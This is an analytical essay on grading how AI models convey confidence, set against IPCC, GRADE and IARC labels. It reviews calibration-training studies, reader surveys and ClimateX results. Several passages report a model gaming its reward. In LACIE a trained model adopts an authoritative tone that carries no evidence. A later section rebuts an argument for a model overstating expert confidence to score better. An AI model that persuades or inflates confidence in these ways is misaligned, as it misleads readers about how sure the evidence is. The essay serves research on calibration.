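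Steyvers and colleagues then varied the wording and length of the explanations. People trusted "I am sure" more than "I am somewhat sure", and "I am not sure" least. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text didn't help them spot errors. A grader who looks only at hedges would miss the effect of length. When the researchers counted only cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, people's judgements came closer to the model's actual accuracy.

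Better judgement of the model did not improve the participants' own answers, because they knew too little about the subjects to replace an answer they doubted. So a well-judged hedge helps mainly when readers can act on the doubt, for example by looking the answer up or preparing for both possibilities.

Research on reliance supports treating a plain answer as a highly confident one, at least for English-speaking readers. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, report that people tend to rely on plain answers even more than on answers that stress certainty, though reliance on plain answers was lower in German and French. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) likewise found that people relied heavily on models' answers whether the confidence was stated or implied. It traced the models' overconfidence to training on human preferences,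 because raters were biased against expressions of uncertainty.

### Training a model on its reader's belief

Damani and colleagues used calibration rewards that score the number a model states, regardless of how readers interpret it. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) score the reader's forecast instead. They call a model linguistically calibrated for a given reader if the forecasts that reader makes after reading the model's text are calibrated.

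The training has two stages. In the first, the model writes many passages on the same topic, and another model merges them into one summary that gives each answer with confidence based on how often it appears. If 90% of the passages give one answer and 5% give another, the summary gives the first with about 90% confidence. The original model then learns to write such summaries itself.

In the second stage, the model writes a passage, and a reader uses it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The logarithmic score of those probabilities determines the model's reward, so the model does best when its passage leads the reader to accurate probabilities. People read too slowly for this kind of training, so Band and colleagues trained small models to imitate a reader.

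They applied the method to Llama 2 7B, using trivia questions. People who read its passages made better-calibrated forecasts than people who read passages from a version trained only to be factually correct, and the two groups were about equally accurate. In tests with simulated readers, the gain in calibration carried over to science and biomedical questions and to biographies.

Both the human and the simulated readers were told to ignore what they already knew, which ordinary readers don't do. The trained model also often states percentages, such as 75% confidence that an engineer designed cars for certain teams. Readers can copy these numbers with little risk of misreading them, so the results show less about whether a model can learn to use words like "likely" well.

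*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trains a model on whether a listener accepts its answers. The model produces ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second model plays the listener and sees each response with the answer removed, so it has to judge by how confident the rest sounds. The best results are a correct answer that the listener accepts and a wrong answer that it rejects. Rejecting a correct answer is worse, and accepting a wrong one is worst. The researchers then train the first model to favor responses with better results.

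When people took the listener's place, they accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model but not significantly fewer correct ones. The model hedged more when it was likely to be wrong, and used a more authoritative tone and added details when it was right.

That last change shows a risk of rewarding a model for its effects on readers. The reward favours anything that persuades the listener, including a tone that carries no evidence. This is tolerable with trivia, because the model is penalised whenever it sounds authoritative about a wrong answer. With climate sensitivity, there is no outcome to check the answer against, so that penalty is missing. A developer could instead use the experts' probability q and reward the model with q ln r + (1 − q) ln(1 − r), which is highest when the reader's probability r equals q. Neither research group tried this.

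LACIE is also too coarse for expert labels. The listener's decision depends on a single cut-off, 66% in the experiments, so the reward doesn't distinguish an answer that sounds 70% certain from one that sounds 99% certain.

### Which reader counts

A passage that is well calibrated for one reader may not be for another. To show this, Rathi and colleagues tested 45 English-German bilinguals in both languages, and did the same with English-French and English-Japanese bilinguals. Each person saw hard trivia questions with only the opening of a model's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on strongly worded answers 79% of the time in Japanese, 66% in English, 62% in German and 55% in French.

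Hedges also had less effect in Japanese. GPT-4o used weak expressions in 59% of its Japanese answers, but bilingual readers relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. The researchers suggest that hedges are so common in Japanese that readers discount them.

Rathi and colleagues estimated how often people would rely on a strongly worded answer that was wrong. They multiplied how often people relied on strongly worded answers by how often such answers from GPT-4o were wrong, and got 7.5% for English and 11.7% for Japanese. These estimates hold only if people rely on right and wrong answers equally often. They also don't show that people were mistaken to rely on strongly worded answers, since those in English were right 89% of the time, which may be good enough for trivia.

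A grader can respond by measuring many readers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) treats perceived confidence as a distribution, with an average and a measure of how closely readers agree. The average Brier loss over a group of readers splits along the same lines:

average of (r − q)² = (average r − q)² + variance of r.

Suppose experts give a claim 90%, and one reader takes the answer to mean 60% while another takes it to mean 90%. Their average is 75%, so the squared error of the average is 0.0225. The variance between readers is also 0.0225, for a total of 0.045. Stronger wording that raises both readings by ten points cuts the total to 0.025, but the variance stays the same, and a grader who reports only the average reading would miss it.

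The choice of readers still affects the score. A climate negotiator who knows the IPCC's definitions and a teenager who has never seen them may need different answers. The grader should name the intended audience, recruit from it, and not treat a score based on American trivia players as valid for everyone. Using a language model as the reader costs less, but it is still a choice of reader that can affect the score. Earlier work cited in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models' interpretations of probability words are much like people's, but are distorted by the models' prior beliefs about the claim.

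### Exaggerating to be understood

If readers interpret every probability term as closer to 50% than experts intend, a model can improve its score by overstating the experts' confidence. One example is a "likely" finding to which experts give a 78% probability, assuming readers interpret each term at the median from the 2009 study.

| Wording | Median reading | Avoidable Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
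| "Likely" | 67% | 0.0121 |
| "Very likely" | 86% | 0.0064 |
| "Likely", with a range beside it | 70% | 0.0064 |

If models are graded by what the typical reader comes to believe, one that upgrades the finding to "very likely" scores better than one that reports it correctly. A defender of the upgrade can argue that words mean what people take them to mean. If the public takes "very likely" to mean 86% and "likely" to mean 67%, then "very likely" conveys 78% more accurately, and choosing it is no more dishonest than avoiding jargon.

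The argument fails when the model attributes the word to the IPCC. The IPCC did not rate the finding "very likely", and a reader who knows the official definitions will conclude that it assigned a probability of at least 90%. The argument is stronger when the model uses the word as its own, because no official definition applies. Even then, the model has to predict how a particular reader will interpret the word, and readers for whom it predicts wrongly will end up overconfident.

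Exaggeration may also stop working once it is common. If Japanese readers discount hedges because they see so many, readers could similarly learn to discount a chatbot's "very likely", and models would then need even stronger words to convey the same confidence.

Budescu proposes changing the definitions openly. His team derived new boundaries from the everyday meanings Americans gave the terms, then applied them to the British and Australian responses in the international survey. About 40% of readings fell within the new ranges, still a minority but more than the 26% that fell within the official ones. He suggests, for example, that "likely" could mean 60 to 85%. Everyone could then look up the same definition, which they can't do when a model substitutes a stronger word without saying so. But the IPCC kept its old boundaries for the Sixth Assessment Report, so a model that adopted new ones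 by itself would add to the confusion.

### Printing the number beside the word

In the last row of the table, adding a range lowers the loss as much as exaggerating does, and the label stays accurate. A range also reduces disagreement between readers, which exaggeration doesn't do. In the international survey, people who saw the numbers read the terms more as the IPCC intended, told them apart better and differed less between languages. In the 2012 survey, the benefit didn't depend on people's ideology or environmental views.

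In the 2009 study, printing the official range in the sentence itself reduced the share of readings outside that range only from 53% to 41%. Perhaps some people didn't read the numbers carefully, or answered with their own opinion of the claim.

People may also misunderstand what a number refers to. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29 about confidence indicators such as "85%" attached to an answer. Some took the percentage as the chance the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

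In an experiment, the same researchers showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with confidence given as a percentage or verbal label, with sources, or with no indicator. The confidence and source indicators had a small effect on how accurate and trustworthy the chatbot seemed. This effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw. Showing uncertainty in more detail may not help much either. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared displays with different levels of detail and found no significant difference in people's confidence in the model's answers.

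The IPCC studies put the number inside a sentence about heatwaves, as "very likely (greater than 90%)", so readers could tell which event it described. The chatbot interviews put a percentage below a paragraph, where it could apply to any claim in the paragraph or to all of them. A model should therefore put the number inside the claim, as in "there is at least a 90% chance that heatwaves will become more frequent". That wording probably avoids some of the confusion Warren and colleagues found, though they didn't test it.

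Confidence levels have no number to print, so a model has to describe the strength of the evidence in plain words. A grader would then have to ask readers how firm they think each of several findings is, and compare their ranking with the order of the expert labels.

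## Whether expert labels are good enough to grade against

A grader who compares a model's answer, or the belief a reader forms from it, with an expert label assumes the label is accurate. If it isn't, the grade will be wrong too. How much this matters depends on whether the label errors are random or all in the same direction.

Suppose each finding has an ideal confidence level, the one a perfectly careful team would choose, and a share e of the labels are one step too high or too low, at random. A model that always gives the ideal level then has an average RPS of e. A second model that is one step off, at random, on a share m of the findings averages e + m − em, ignoring the ends of the scale. The first model still scores better, but the label errors shrink its lead from m to m(1 − e). If 30% of the labels and 20% of the second model's answers are off, the lead falls from 0.20 to 0.14,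 and the grader needs more claims to detect it.

If all the labels in a field are one step too low, a model that copies them scores a perfect 0 and a model that gives the ideal level scores 1 on every claim.

### What a label measures

IPCC authors don't all mean the same thing by a likelihood term. The philosopher Wüthrich distinguished two readings in 2017. On the first, authors use both scales to express how strongly they believe a finding, choosing likelihood terms when they have numbers and confidence levels when they don't. On the second, they use a likelihood term to report the output of a particular statistical analysis or climate model, and a confidence level to express how much they trust the finding.

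The IPCC's 2019 special report on the ocean, for example, calls it very likely that Arctic sea ice shrank in every month of the year between 1979 and 2018. On the first reading, "very likely" is the authors' verdict, roughly equivalent to "very high confidence", so a model that gives the finding 80% understates their confidence. On the second, it means that an analysis gave a probability of at least 90%, which is only one piece of evidence for the verdict. The model's 80% may then be consistent with the analysis, with the difference allowing for flaws in the method.

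Janzwood interviewed 14 people involved in two special reports, mostly chapter authors, and their answers largely fitted the second reading. But one author treated the scales as interchangeable, describing "very confident" and "very likely" as similar levels of trust. Janzwood argues that a likelihood term on its own should imply high confidence only in the quality of the analysis, and that authors should state their confidence in the finding separately.

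Bradley and colleagues propose attaching a confidence level to a range of probabilities. From the same evidence, authors could give a wide range with higher confidence or a narrow one with lower confidence, such as 60–100% with very high confidence, 75–95% with high confidence and 80–90% with medium confidence. Nested ranges would suit a grader, who could look for the narrowest one that contains the model's figure. But philosophers disagree about whether the IPCC could apply the scheme coherently, and one objection is that it could mislead readers.

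A likelihood term in a sentence may not express confidence in the sentence's main claim. In slides for a talk, Skea (2025), who chairs the IPCC, gives an example of "over-enthusiastic use of likelihood language" from its fifth report. The example describes countries' emissions pledges as inconsistent with low-cost pathways that are "at least about as likely as not" to keep warming below 2°C. The phrase defines the group of pathways, not how sure the authors are that the pledges are inconsistent with them. A program that collects labels by searching for the official terms could label the finding itself "about as likely as not."

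### How consistently authors assign labels

Janzwood also counted the uncertainty terms in three IPCC special reports from 2018 and 2019, on 1.5°C of warming, on land, and on the ocean and ice. Confidence levels made up 79% of the terms in the warming report's summary for policymakers, 94% in the land report's and 99% in the ocean and ice report's. Low-certainty terms were fairly common in the chapters but almost absent from the summaries. Interviewees explained that space is short and that governments may ask why a summary includes something its authors doubt.

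Summaries therefore give a grader a skewed sample. If 70% of the findings in a test are labelled "high confidence", a model that answers "high confidence" every time will match 70% of the labels without assessing any of the findings. Taking claims from the chapters gives a better spread of confidence levels.

Authors often combine several chapter findings into one summary statement with a single label. A grader who splits that statement into separate claims should look up each claim's own label in the chapter, because the combined label may not fit any of them.

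The interviews also show how labels can become inconsistent. Most authors treated the step from evidence and agreement to confidence as more or less a formula, although the official guidance provides none. Two thought that assigning a confidence level also meant taking personal responsibility for the judgement. Some teams wrote their text first and added labels later, and one author had been encouraged to end every section with a labelled sentence. Another described lowering glacier projections to medium confidence because the models were simple, but said the team had not done this consistently. Janzwood's sample was small, and only two interviewees had worked on a physical-science report, where likelihood terms are most common.

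In 2018, a larger survey asked authors working on the IPCC's sixth assessment cycle how they used the scales (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022, *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*). In all, 346 people followed the survey link, but many skipped questions. Only 16 physical scientists answered the question about the guidance on confidence, and 81% of them said they followed it always or very frequently. The figure was 69% for earth scientists and between 50% and 53% for life scientists, social scientists and engineers.

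Between 210 and 247 authors gave a confidence level for each of seven combinations of evidence and agreement. As the guidance intends, they chose higher levels for stronger combinations, though they gave evidence somewhat more weight than agreement. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, the guidance tells authors to report just those two ratings. Only 12% chose the option of not using a confidence level in that case, and most of the others gave a level that the guidance says to leave out.

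The researchers then showed authors a likelihood term with a confidence level and asked what range of probabilities it conveyed. They counted an answer as accurate if it fell inside the official range.

| Wording shown | Official range | Authors' ranges that fell inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 66–100% | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 66–100% | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 0–10% | 42% |
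| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 0–10% | 20% |

The test is as strict as the similar one for lay readers, and many of these authors may have been new to the IPCC. Chapter authors can check the official table and get comments from reviewers, so published labels are probably more consistent than these answers.

The drop between "high" and "medium" is harder to excuse, because the official range for "likely" doesn't depend on the confidence level. With medium confidence, the authors widened their ranges and moved both ends towards 50%, partly merging two scales that the guidance keeps separate. This is compatible with the view of Bradley and colleagues that wider ranges go with higher confidence, although Kause and colleagues contrast the two. Bradley and colleagues vary the range while keeping the evidence fixed, whereas in the survey the word "likely" stayed fixed and the lower confidence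 level suggested weaker evidence.

A "likely" finding with medium confidence is a poor source of a numerical target for grading. If its authors would put the lower end of the probability range well below 66%, a grader shouldn't penalise a model for answering 60%.

Some authors doubt that the scales suit their field. One asked in a survey comment, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?" Methods for combining evidence also differ between fields. Climate modellers run coordinated comparisons of many models, which IPCC authors can draw on. For evidence about real-world policies and their effects, IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a briefing paper written for two workshops and not endorsed by the IPCC, describes traditional literature reviews as the dominant approach. These reviews often have no written protocol and can miss relevant studies. Labels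 on physical findings are therefore probably more dependable than labels on policy findings.

*Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, a January 2026 preprint by Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, argues that applying the present framework often produces confidence statements based on expert judgement rather than on a process others could repeat. It proposes basing the statements on systematic reviews, which search for and assess studies under explicit rules, and offers interim steps for topics that have no such review. Michael Mastrandrea, the lead author of the 2010 guidance, is a co-author. The procedure covers only quantitative studies of policies already in force. If the IPCC adopted it, a grader could check whether two teams following the same steps reach the same label.

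### Too cautious or too confident

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They found that IPCC assessments had underpredicted some aspects of global warming and that overprediction was less common. They attribute this to scientific norms such as restraint and scepticism, which make an alarming claim riskier for a scientist's reputation than a mild one.

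Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, counted the labels in the physical-science volume of the fifth report. They found that the average confidence level was medium, and they call the tone remarkably conservative. But a count of labels can't show that the labels are too low, because "medium" is correct if the evidence on a typical open question is of medium strength. Showing bias would require comparing the labels with the underlying evidence or with what happened later.

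The 2010 guidance warns instead that groups grow overconfident. Both problems can occur at once, because a panel can understate how bad something will be and still be too sure of its estimate. Suppose a panel gives a very likely range of 20 to 60 cm for sea-level rise, and the sea rises by 70 cm. The panel underestimated the rise and was too confident in its range. Raising all of its confidence levels to correct for caution would make the overconfidence worse. The evidence for "least drama" is therefore a poor reason to raise all the labels.

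A direct check would be to count how many labelled findings from old assessments held up, but little work of this kind has been published. Researchers have compared past projections of warming with later temperatures, which tests the climate models more than the labels. Many old findings are also too vague to check, or are about the end of the century and can't be checked yet.

One feasible version would take 100 high-confidence and 100 medium-confidence findings from the 2007 or 2013 IPCC report. Specialists who couldn't see the labels would then judge which findings had held up. If 95 of the first group and 80 of the second had, the gap would be more than three standard errors, which would be good evidence that high-confidence findings are more reliable than medium-confidence ones. The specialists should not just consult the next IPCC report, since its authors may share their predecessors'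 habits. Until someone runs this test, the case for trusting the labels depends mostly on the care that goes into making them.

### How long a label holds

The labels in the Sixth Assessment Report date from 2021 to 2023, and they'll remain the IPCC's latest comprehensive set for some time. In October 2026, governments failed for the sixth time to agree when to publish the three main volumes of the Seventh Assessment Report (Carbon Brief, *Q&A*, 2026). *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) describes the four timetables they were considering. Under all four, the physical-science volume would come out in April or May 2028 and the last volume between September 2028 and July 2029. On 4 December, the governments agreed a 2027 budget but left the timetable to their next in-person meeting (Basu, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline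 continues*, 2026).

By May 2028, the 2021 labels will be almost seven years old. The volume of climate literature doubles every five to six years, according to the IPCC briefing paper. At that rate, most of the papers that exist by then will have appeared since the 2021 report. Most labels may still be right. New heatwave studies are unlikely to overturn a virtually certain trend, but a medium-confidence finding that depends on a handful of studies could easily change.

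How authors assign labels may change more slowly than the literature. The briefing paper for two workshops in February 2026 still refers to the 2010 guidance for confidence statements. One workshop, on methods of assessment, was asked to consider how systematic reviews could strengthen the IPCC's treatment of uncertainty and how authors might use AI. Both workshops produced recommendations, according to the University of Reading, which hosted them. In its report on the other workshop, about Indigenous, local and practitioner knowledge, the IPCC (2026) stresses that these recommendations are not decisions. They take effect only if author teams, the IPCC's elected leadership or governments act on them.

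Labels lose their independence if language models help to assign them. A model could then score well by agreeing with another model, or with an earlier version of itself. The rules for the first report of the new cycle, on climate change and cities, guard against this by barring authors from using AI to write assessment text or draw scientific conclusions. Authors may use it for tasks such as searching and translation, with documentation and checks. Each chapter must declare its use of AI, and a grader who adopts new labels should keep a record of those declarations.

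### When a model may depart from a label

New evidence is the simplest reason to disagree with a label. If experts put a "likely" finding at 78%, the odds that it is true are about 3.5 to 1. A new study whose result is three times as probable if the finding is true raises the odds to about 10.6 to 1, or 91%, which makes the finding "very likely". A weaker study, with a ratio of 1.5, raises the probability to only 84%, which is still "likely". One good study can therefore justify moving the label one step, but a model that moves it further should be able to cite more evidence.

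Graders can reduce the problem of outdated labels by putting a date in the question. "How confident was the IPCC in 2021?" has a fixed answer, while "How sure are scientists now?" needs a label that someone has recently checked. A model shouldn't lose marks for giving an up-to-date answer to the second question.

Expert labels can be wrong. In its 2007 report, the IPCC called the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 "very high" if warming continued at its current rate. The claim had no sound scientific source, and the IPCC expressed regret for it in 2010. Skea includes the episode, known as "Himalayagate", in the slides for the 2025 talk. A grader using the original label would have rewarded models that repeated the mistake and penalised those that corrected it. Graders should check for published corrections before a test and remove any label the assessors have withdrawn.

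It is much harder to verify that a model has better judgement than the experts. The briefing paper rules this out, listing confidence and likelihood ratings among the things that AI "cannot" assign. It attributes such limits to the way AI systems work and says incremental improvements are not expected to remove them. Its best argument is that experts draw on knowledge they may not have published yet, which a model can't get from the literature. That is a good reason to expect some reasonable disagreement between models and experts, but it doesn't show that a model must be worse at weighing the published evidence, which would have to be tested.

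There is evidence that AI systems can beat people at some kinds of judgement under uncertainty. According to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026), AI systems took the top two places in September's Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before. That result would make it hard to defend a rule that a model must always defer to human judgement.

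But skill at forecasting may not carry over to assessing evidence. Contest questions have clear wording and definite answers within months, so developers can measure a system's errors and correct them. A forecaster can also do well by knowing how often similar events happen and following the news closely. To judge whether a few studies of ancient sediments justify medium confidence in a temperature from 3 million years ago, a model has to decide whether the methods are sound and whether the studies share a flaw, and no later result will show whether it decided correctly. Igoe and colleagues found that even within biology, skill at picking out supported hypotheses barely carried over to a new domain.

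A grader should allow a model to disagree with the expert label, but should check the model's reason before accepting its answer. If the model reports both the label and its own view, specialists who don't know which answer came from the model can judge whether that reason is sound. Without that check, any mistake about a label could be passed off as a justified disagreement.

The next IPCC assessment offers another check on the 2021 labels. A grader could record now where models disagree with those labels, then count in 2028 or 2029 how many have moved in the direction the models predicted. If the models assign higher confidence than the IPCC to 50 findings and lower confidence to 50 others, and the IPCC later changes 40 of these labels, about 20 would move in the predicted direction by chance alone. If 32 did, that would be strong evidence of good judgement. The models would have to answer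 before the new drafts circulate, and if the new panel repeated an old mistake, the check would still count against a model that had found it.

### Labels in medicine and cancer research

A grader can use labels from other fields to test whether a model's judgement extends beyond climate science. In medicine, many reviewers use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluations), which rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low.

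Reviewers then consider five problems that can lower the rating. The studies may have design flaws (risk of bias) or conflicting results (inconsistency). They may involve different patients or treatments from those in the question (indirectness), or have too little data for a precise answer (imprecision). Researchers may also have left unfavourable results unpublished (publication bias). The IPCC briefing paper describes such frameworks as complementary to the IPCC's guidance.

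Reviewers still have to judge how serious each problem is, but they record a reason each time they lower a rating, so a grader can compare the model's reasons with theirs. Suppose reviewers lower a rating to "moderate" because the trials were small. If a model also rates the evidence "moderate" but attributes this to disagreement between trials that in fact agree, its rating is correct but its reason is wrong.

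A GRADE rating applies to the estimated effect of a treatment on a particular outcome. Reviewers can have high certainty that a drug lowers blood pressure but low certainty that it prevents deaths. They can also have high certainty that a drug does almost nothing, so a grader who reads "high certainty" as "the drug works" will mark good answers wrong.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, sorts substances and exposures into groups by how strong the evidence is that they can cause cancer.

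| IARC group | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic to humans |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic to humans |
| 3 | Not classifiable as to its carcinogenicity to humans |

The groups rate the evidence that something is a hazard, meaning that it can cause cancer under some circumstances. They don't rate the size of the risk. Tobacco smoking and processed meat are both in Group 1 because the evidence is strong for both, although smoking causes far more cancer. The answer "processed meat certainly can cause cancer, but the added risk for most people is small" agrees with the label. An answer that calls processed meat as dangerous as smoking contains a factual error, even if its confidence matches the group.

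Groups 1, 2A and 2B run from stronger to weaker evidence, so a grader can score them with the RPS. IARC uses Group 3 mostly when the evidence is too poor to support a classification. It doesn't mean that a substance is safe, so it doesn't belong at the bottom of that scale. If a grader puts it there, a model that wrongly says "this almost certainly doesn't cause cancer" could get full marks for a Group 3 substance. IARC once had a Group 4 for things that probably don't cause cancer, but dropped it in 2019.

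A grader can avoid the problem by first asking whether the evidence allows a classification, a yes-or-no question that suits the Brier score. For substances outside Group 3, the grader then asks how strong the evidence is. The same approach works for IPCC findings that have ratings for evidence and agreement but no confidence level.

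## How models do on claims that experts have labelled

Researchers can test a model against expert labels, even imperfect ones, by taking a finding from an assessment, hiding its confidence level, and asking the model which level the experts chose. Four research groups ran tests of this kind on climate assessments between 2023 and 2026. Without search or extra evidence, the best models gave the experts' label a little over half the time. In two of the tests, a model that answered "high" every time would have done as well.

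### ClimateX in 2023

The oldest of these tests uses ClimateX, the collection of 8,094 sentences from the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report. Lacombe and colleagues set aside 300 of them for testing: 50 with low confidence, 100 with medium, 100 with high and 50 with very high. In June 2023 they tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Cohere's Command-XL, which newer models have long since replaced. They told the models that each statement came from the IPCC report and asked how climate scientists had rated it. GPT-4 gave the right level for 44.3% of the statements, and for 47.0% when the prompt included one labelled example of each level. Always answering "high" would score 33.3%.

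The researchers also numbered the levels from 0 to 3 and averaged each rater's answers. They asked three college-educated volunteers with no climate expertise to rate the same statements.

| Experts' label | Its number | GPT-4's average, with examples | Volunteers' average | Average from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 1.06 | 1.46 | 1.50 |
| Medium | 1 | 1.41 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| High | 2 | 1.88 | 1.89 | 1.50 |
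| Very high | 3 | 1.98 | 1.88 | 1.50 |

Lacombe and colleagues conclude that the models overstate certainty on low- and medium-confidence claims. On average, GPT-4 rated low-confidence claims slightly above medium and very-high-confidence claims a full level too low. Random guessing produces both errors in a more extreme form, because claims at the bottom of the scale can only be overrated and those at the top can only be underrated. GPT-4's average over all 300 statements was 1.60, close to the experts' 1.50, so its main fault was that it barely separated weak findings from strong ones. It answered "low" only about six times in the whole test. Command-XL was overconfident overall, with an average of 2.18, and either fault would leave a reader too sure of the weakest findings.

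Some of the models' success probably came from memory. The physical-science volume appeared in August 2021, just before GPT-3.5's training data ends, and the other two volumes appeared in 2022. For each step up in the experts' labels, GPT-3.5's average rating rose by 0.44 of a level on the first volume but by only 0.19 on the later two. Lacombe and colleagues think recall is the more likely explanation, though they note that the volumes also cover different subjects, some of which may be better covered in a model's training data.

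### Newer models, similar scores

In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) gave the 300 statements to a wider range of models. They also trained RoBERTa-Large, a small language model with 355 million parameters, on the remaining 7,794 labelled sentences. The table shows some of the results and the score for always giving the same answer. A positive average error means the rater chose higher levels than the experts did, on average.

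| Rater | Accuracy | Average error, in levels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% | +0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search | 88.3% | +0.10 |
| RoBERTa-Large, trained on ClimateX | 53.7% | not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% | +0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% | +0.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.1% | 0.00 |
| Keyword script written by o3 | 40.7% | +0.17 |
| Three non-experts | 36.2% | not reported |
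| Always "high" | 33.3% | +0.50 |

Newer models have replaced these too. With only 300 statements, a score near 50% has a margin of error of 5 to 6 percentage points, so the order of neighbouring rows means little. The small trained model's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro is 15 statements and could be luck. *LLMs Performance Evaluation* (2025), a study from Stony Brook University and Brookhaven National Laboratory, tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4.5-preview, on ClimateX. It reports a best score of 51.33%, which is also too close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's score to count as progress.

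The volunteers are a weak point of comparison because there were only three of them and their 36.2% is barely above the score for always giving the same answer. Lacombe and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that should be zero when a rater does no better than chance. But they set chance at 25%, the rate for random guessing, so always answering "high" would give a kappa of 11%, compared with the volunteers' 15%. Nobody has measured how well climate scientists do on these statements. Lacombe and colleagues suspect that even climate scientists might struggle, which would make a model's 50% look better.

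Like the RPS, the average error treats all steps between levels as equal. It also lets opposite errors cancel, so Llama 3 8B had almost no average error even though it gave the wrong level for 59% of the statements. A model that rates one "low" finding as "medium" and one "very high" finding as "high" also has an average error of zero. If a grader counted the step from high to very high as half the size of the others, the same two answers would be overconfident by a quarter of a level on average.

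The test's format also affects this figure. When Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled all 300 statements in a single response, its accuracy fell only to 45.3%, but its average error rose from +0.07 to +0.35.

*Climate in the Machine*, a doctoral thesis, compared answers from GPT models with expert ratings in the IPCC's 2023 *Synthesis Report* and found that the models systematically overestimated the impacts of climate change. A grader should keep that error separate from overclaiming, since a model can overstate a flood's severity while expressing the right level of confidence.

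### Clues in the wording

OpenAI's o3 wrote the keyword script after the researchers repeatedly prompted it to label the whole file of statements. The script labelled sentences "high" if they contained "very likely", "medium" if they contained "suggest" and "low" if they contained "unlikely". It used no knowledge of the climate, but its accuracy was 7 points higher than always giving the same answer would achieve, compared with 15 points higher for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Word-matching could therefore account for about half of Gemini's advantage, although the script and Gemini may have been right about different statements.

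These words are relevant to the label. IPCC authors may write "suggest" because the evidence is weak. But a model that picks up these hedges has not judged the evidence itself, and it can't rely on them when a user asks a question in ordinary language.

According to the dataset's online description, *IPCC Confidence in Climate Statements*, the researchers removed six stray confidence labels from the middle of test sentences and cut openings such as "However" and "In summary" from 29 others. They don't mention removing hedges like "suggest", and they warn that models may be responding to linguistic cues.

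RoBERTa-Large's score also suggests that such cues exist. A model that small is unlikely to have learned more climate science than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it could have learned from thousands of labelled examples which phrases and topics go with which label.

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Calamai, Balalau and Suchanek (2025) found that a method based only on word frequencies did almost as well on average as GPT-4o-mini across 29 other sets of climate-related texts, on tasks such as detecting companies' environmental claims. Their average macro-F1 scores, which give rare and common categories equal weight, were 69.2% for the word-frequency method and 69.8% for GPT-4o-mini. ClimateX was not one of the 29 sets, but a similar check would be easy to run on it. A researcher could rewrite the statements without their hedges and run o3's script again. If the script's score fell to 33% while a model's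 score held steady, the model must be using something other than the hedges.

### Search may find the label itself

Web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues infer that access to evidence limits these models more than their reasoning does. The abstract of a companion version, *Think with Moderation*, likewise says that search essentially solves the task.

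A simpler explanation is that the models found the answers. The test sentences come almost word for word from public reports, in which the confidence level follows each sentence in brackets. The paper describes no step that keeps those reports, or pages quoting them, out of the search results, so a search for a sentence could return its hidden label.

Another experiment makes this explanation more likely. In *Can Reasoning LLMs Synthesize Complex Climate Statements?*, Lu (2025) gave models the IPCC's discussion of the evidence for a finding and hid the label. The best model chose the correct level 66% of the time, with three levels to choose from instead of four. Pages from a web search are unlikely to be a much better basis for judgement than the passage the IPCC wrote to support its conclusion. Two careful teams may also choose different levels, so even an excellent judge of evidence might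 not match 89% of the labels.

When someone asks how confident the IPCC is in a finding, a model with search can probably supply the published answer. That is useful, but it doesn't help with claims that no panel has assessed. To find out whether a model can judge a claim without looking up its label, a researcher could block the reports and every page that quotes them. An easier check would be to record whether the search results contained the test sentence, and compare the model's accuracy in each case.

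### Does longer thinking cause overconfidence?

In their 2025 paper, Lacombe and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, which lets users limit how many tokens it uses for reasoning before it answers. Its accuracy was 41.7% with no reasoning, peaked at 45.0% with limits of 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. The researchers conclude that longer reasoning "consistently impairs" calibration.

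The accuracy figures only weakly support "consistently". The early gain is a net ten statements out of 300. Every budget used the same statements, so whether that gain could be chance depends on how many answers changed between right and wrong, which the paper does not report. If more than 25 did, the gain is within two standard errors of zero. The fall from the peak to the lowest point is 28 statements, which is harder to attribute to chance, but comparing the best and worst of many budgets exaggerates any difference. Accuracy with the longest reasoning was also no lower than with none.

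The evidence on overconfidence is better. As the token budget rose from 0 to 384, the model's average rating went from 6% above the experts' to 21.3% above. If those percentages are relative to the experts' average of 1.5, the shift is about 0.23 of a level per statement, which is more than chance would normally produce with 300 statements. This figure still assumes that the levels are equally spaced.

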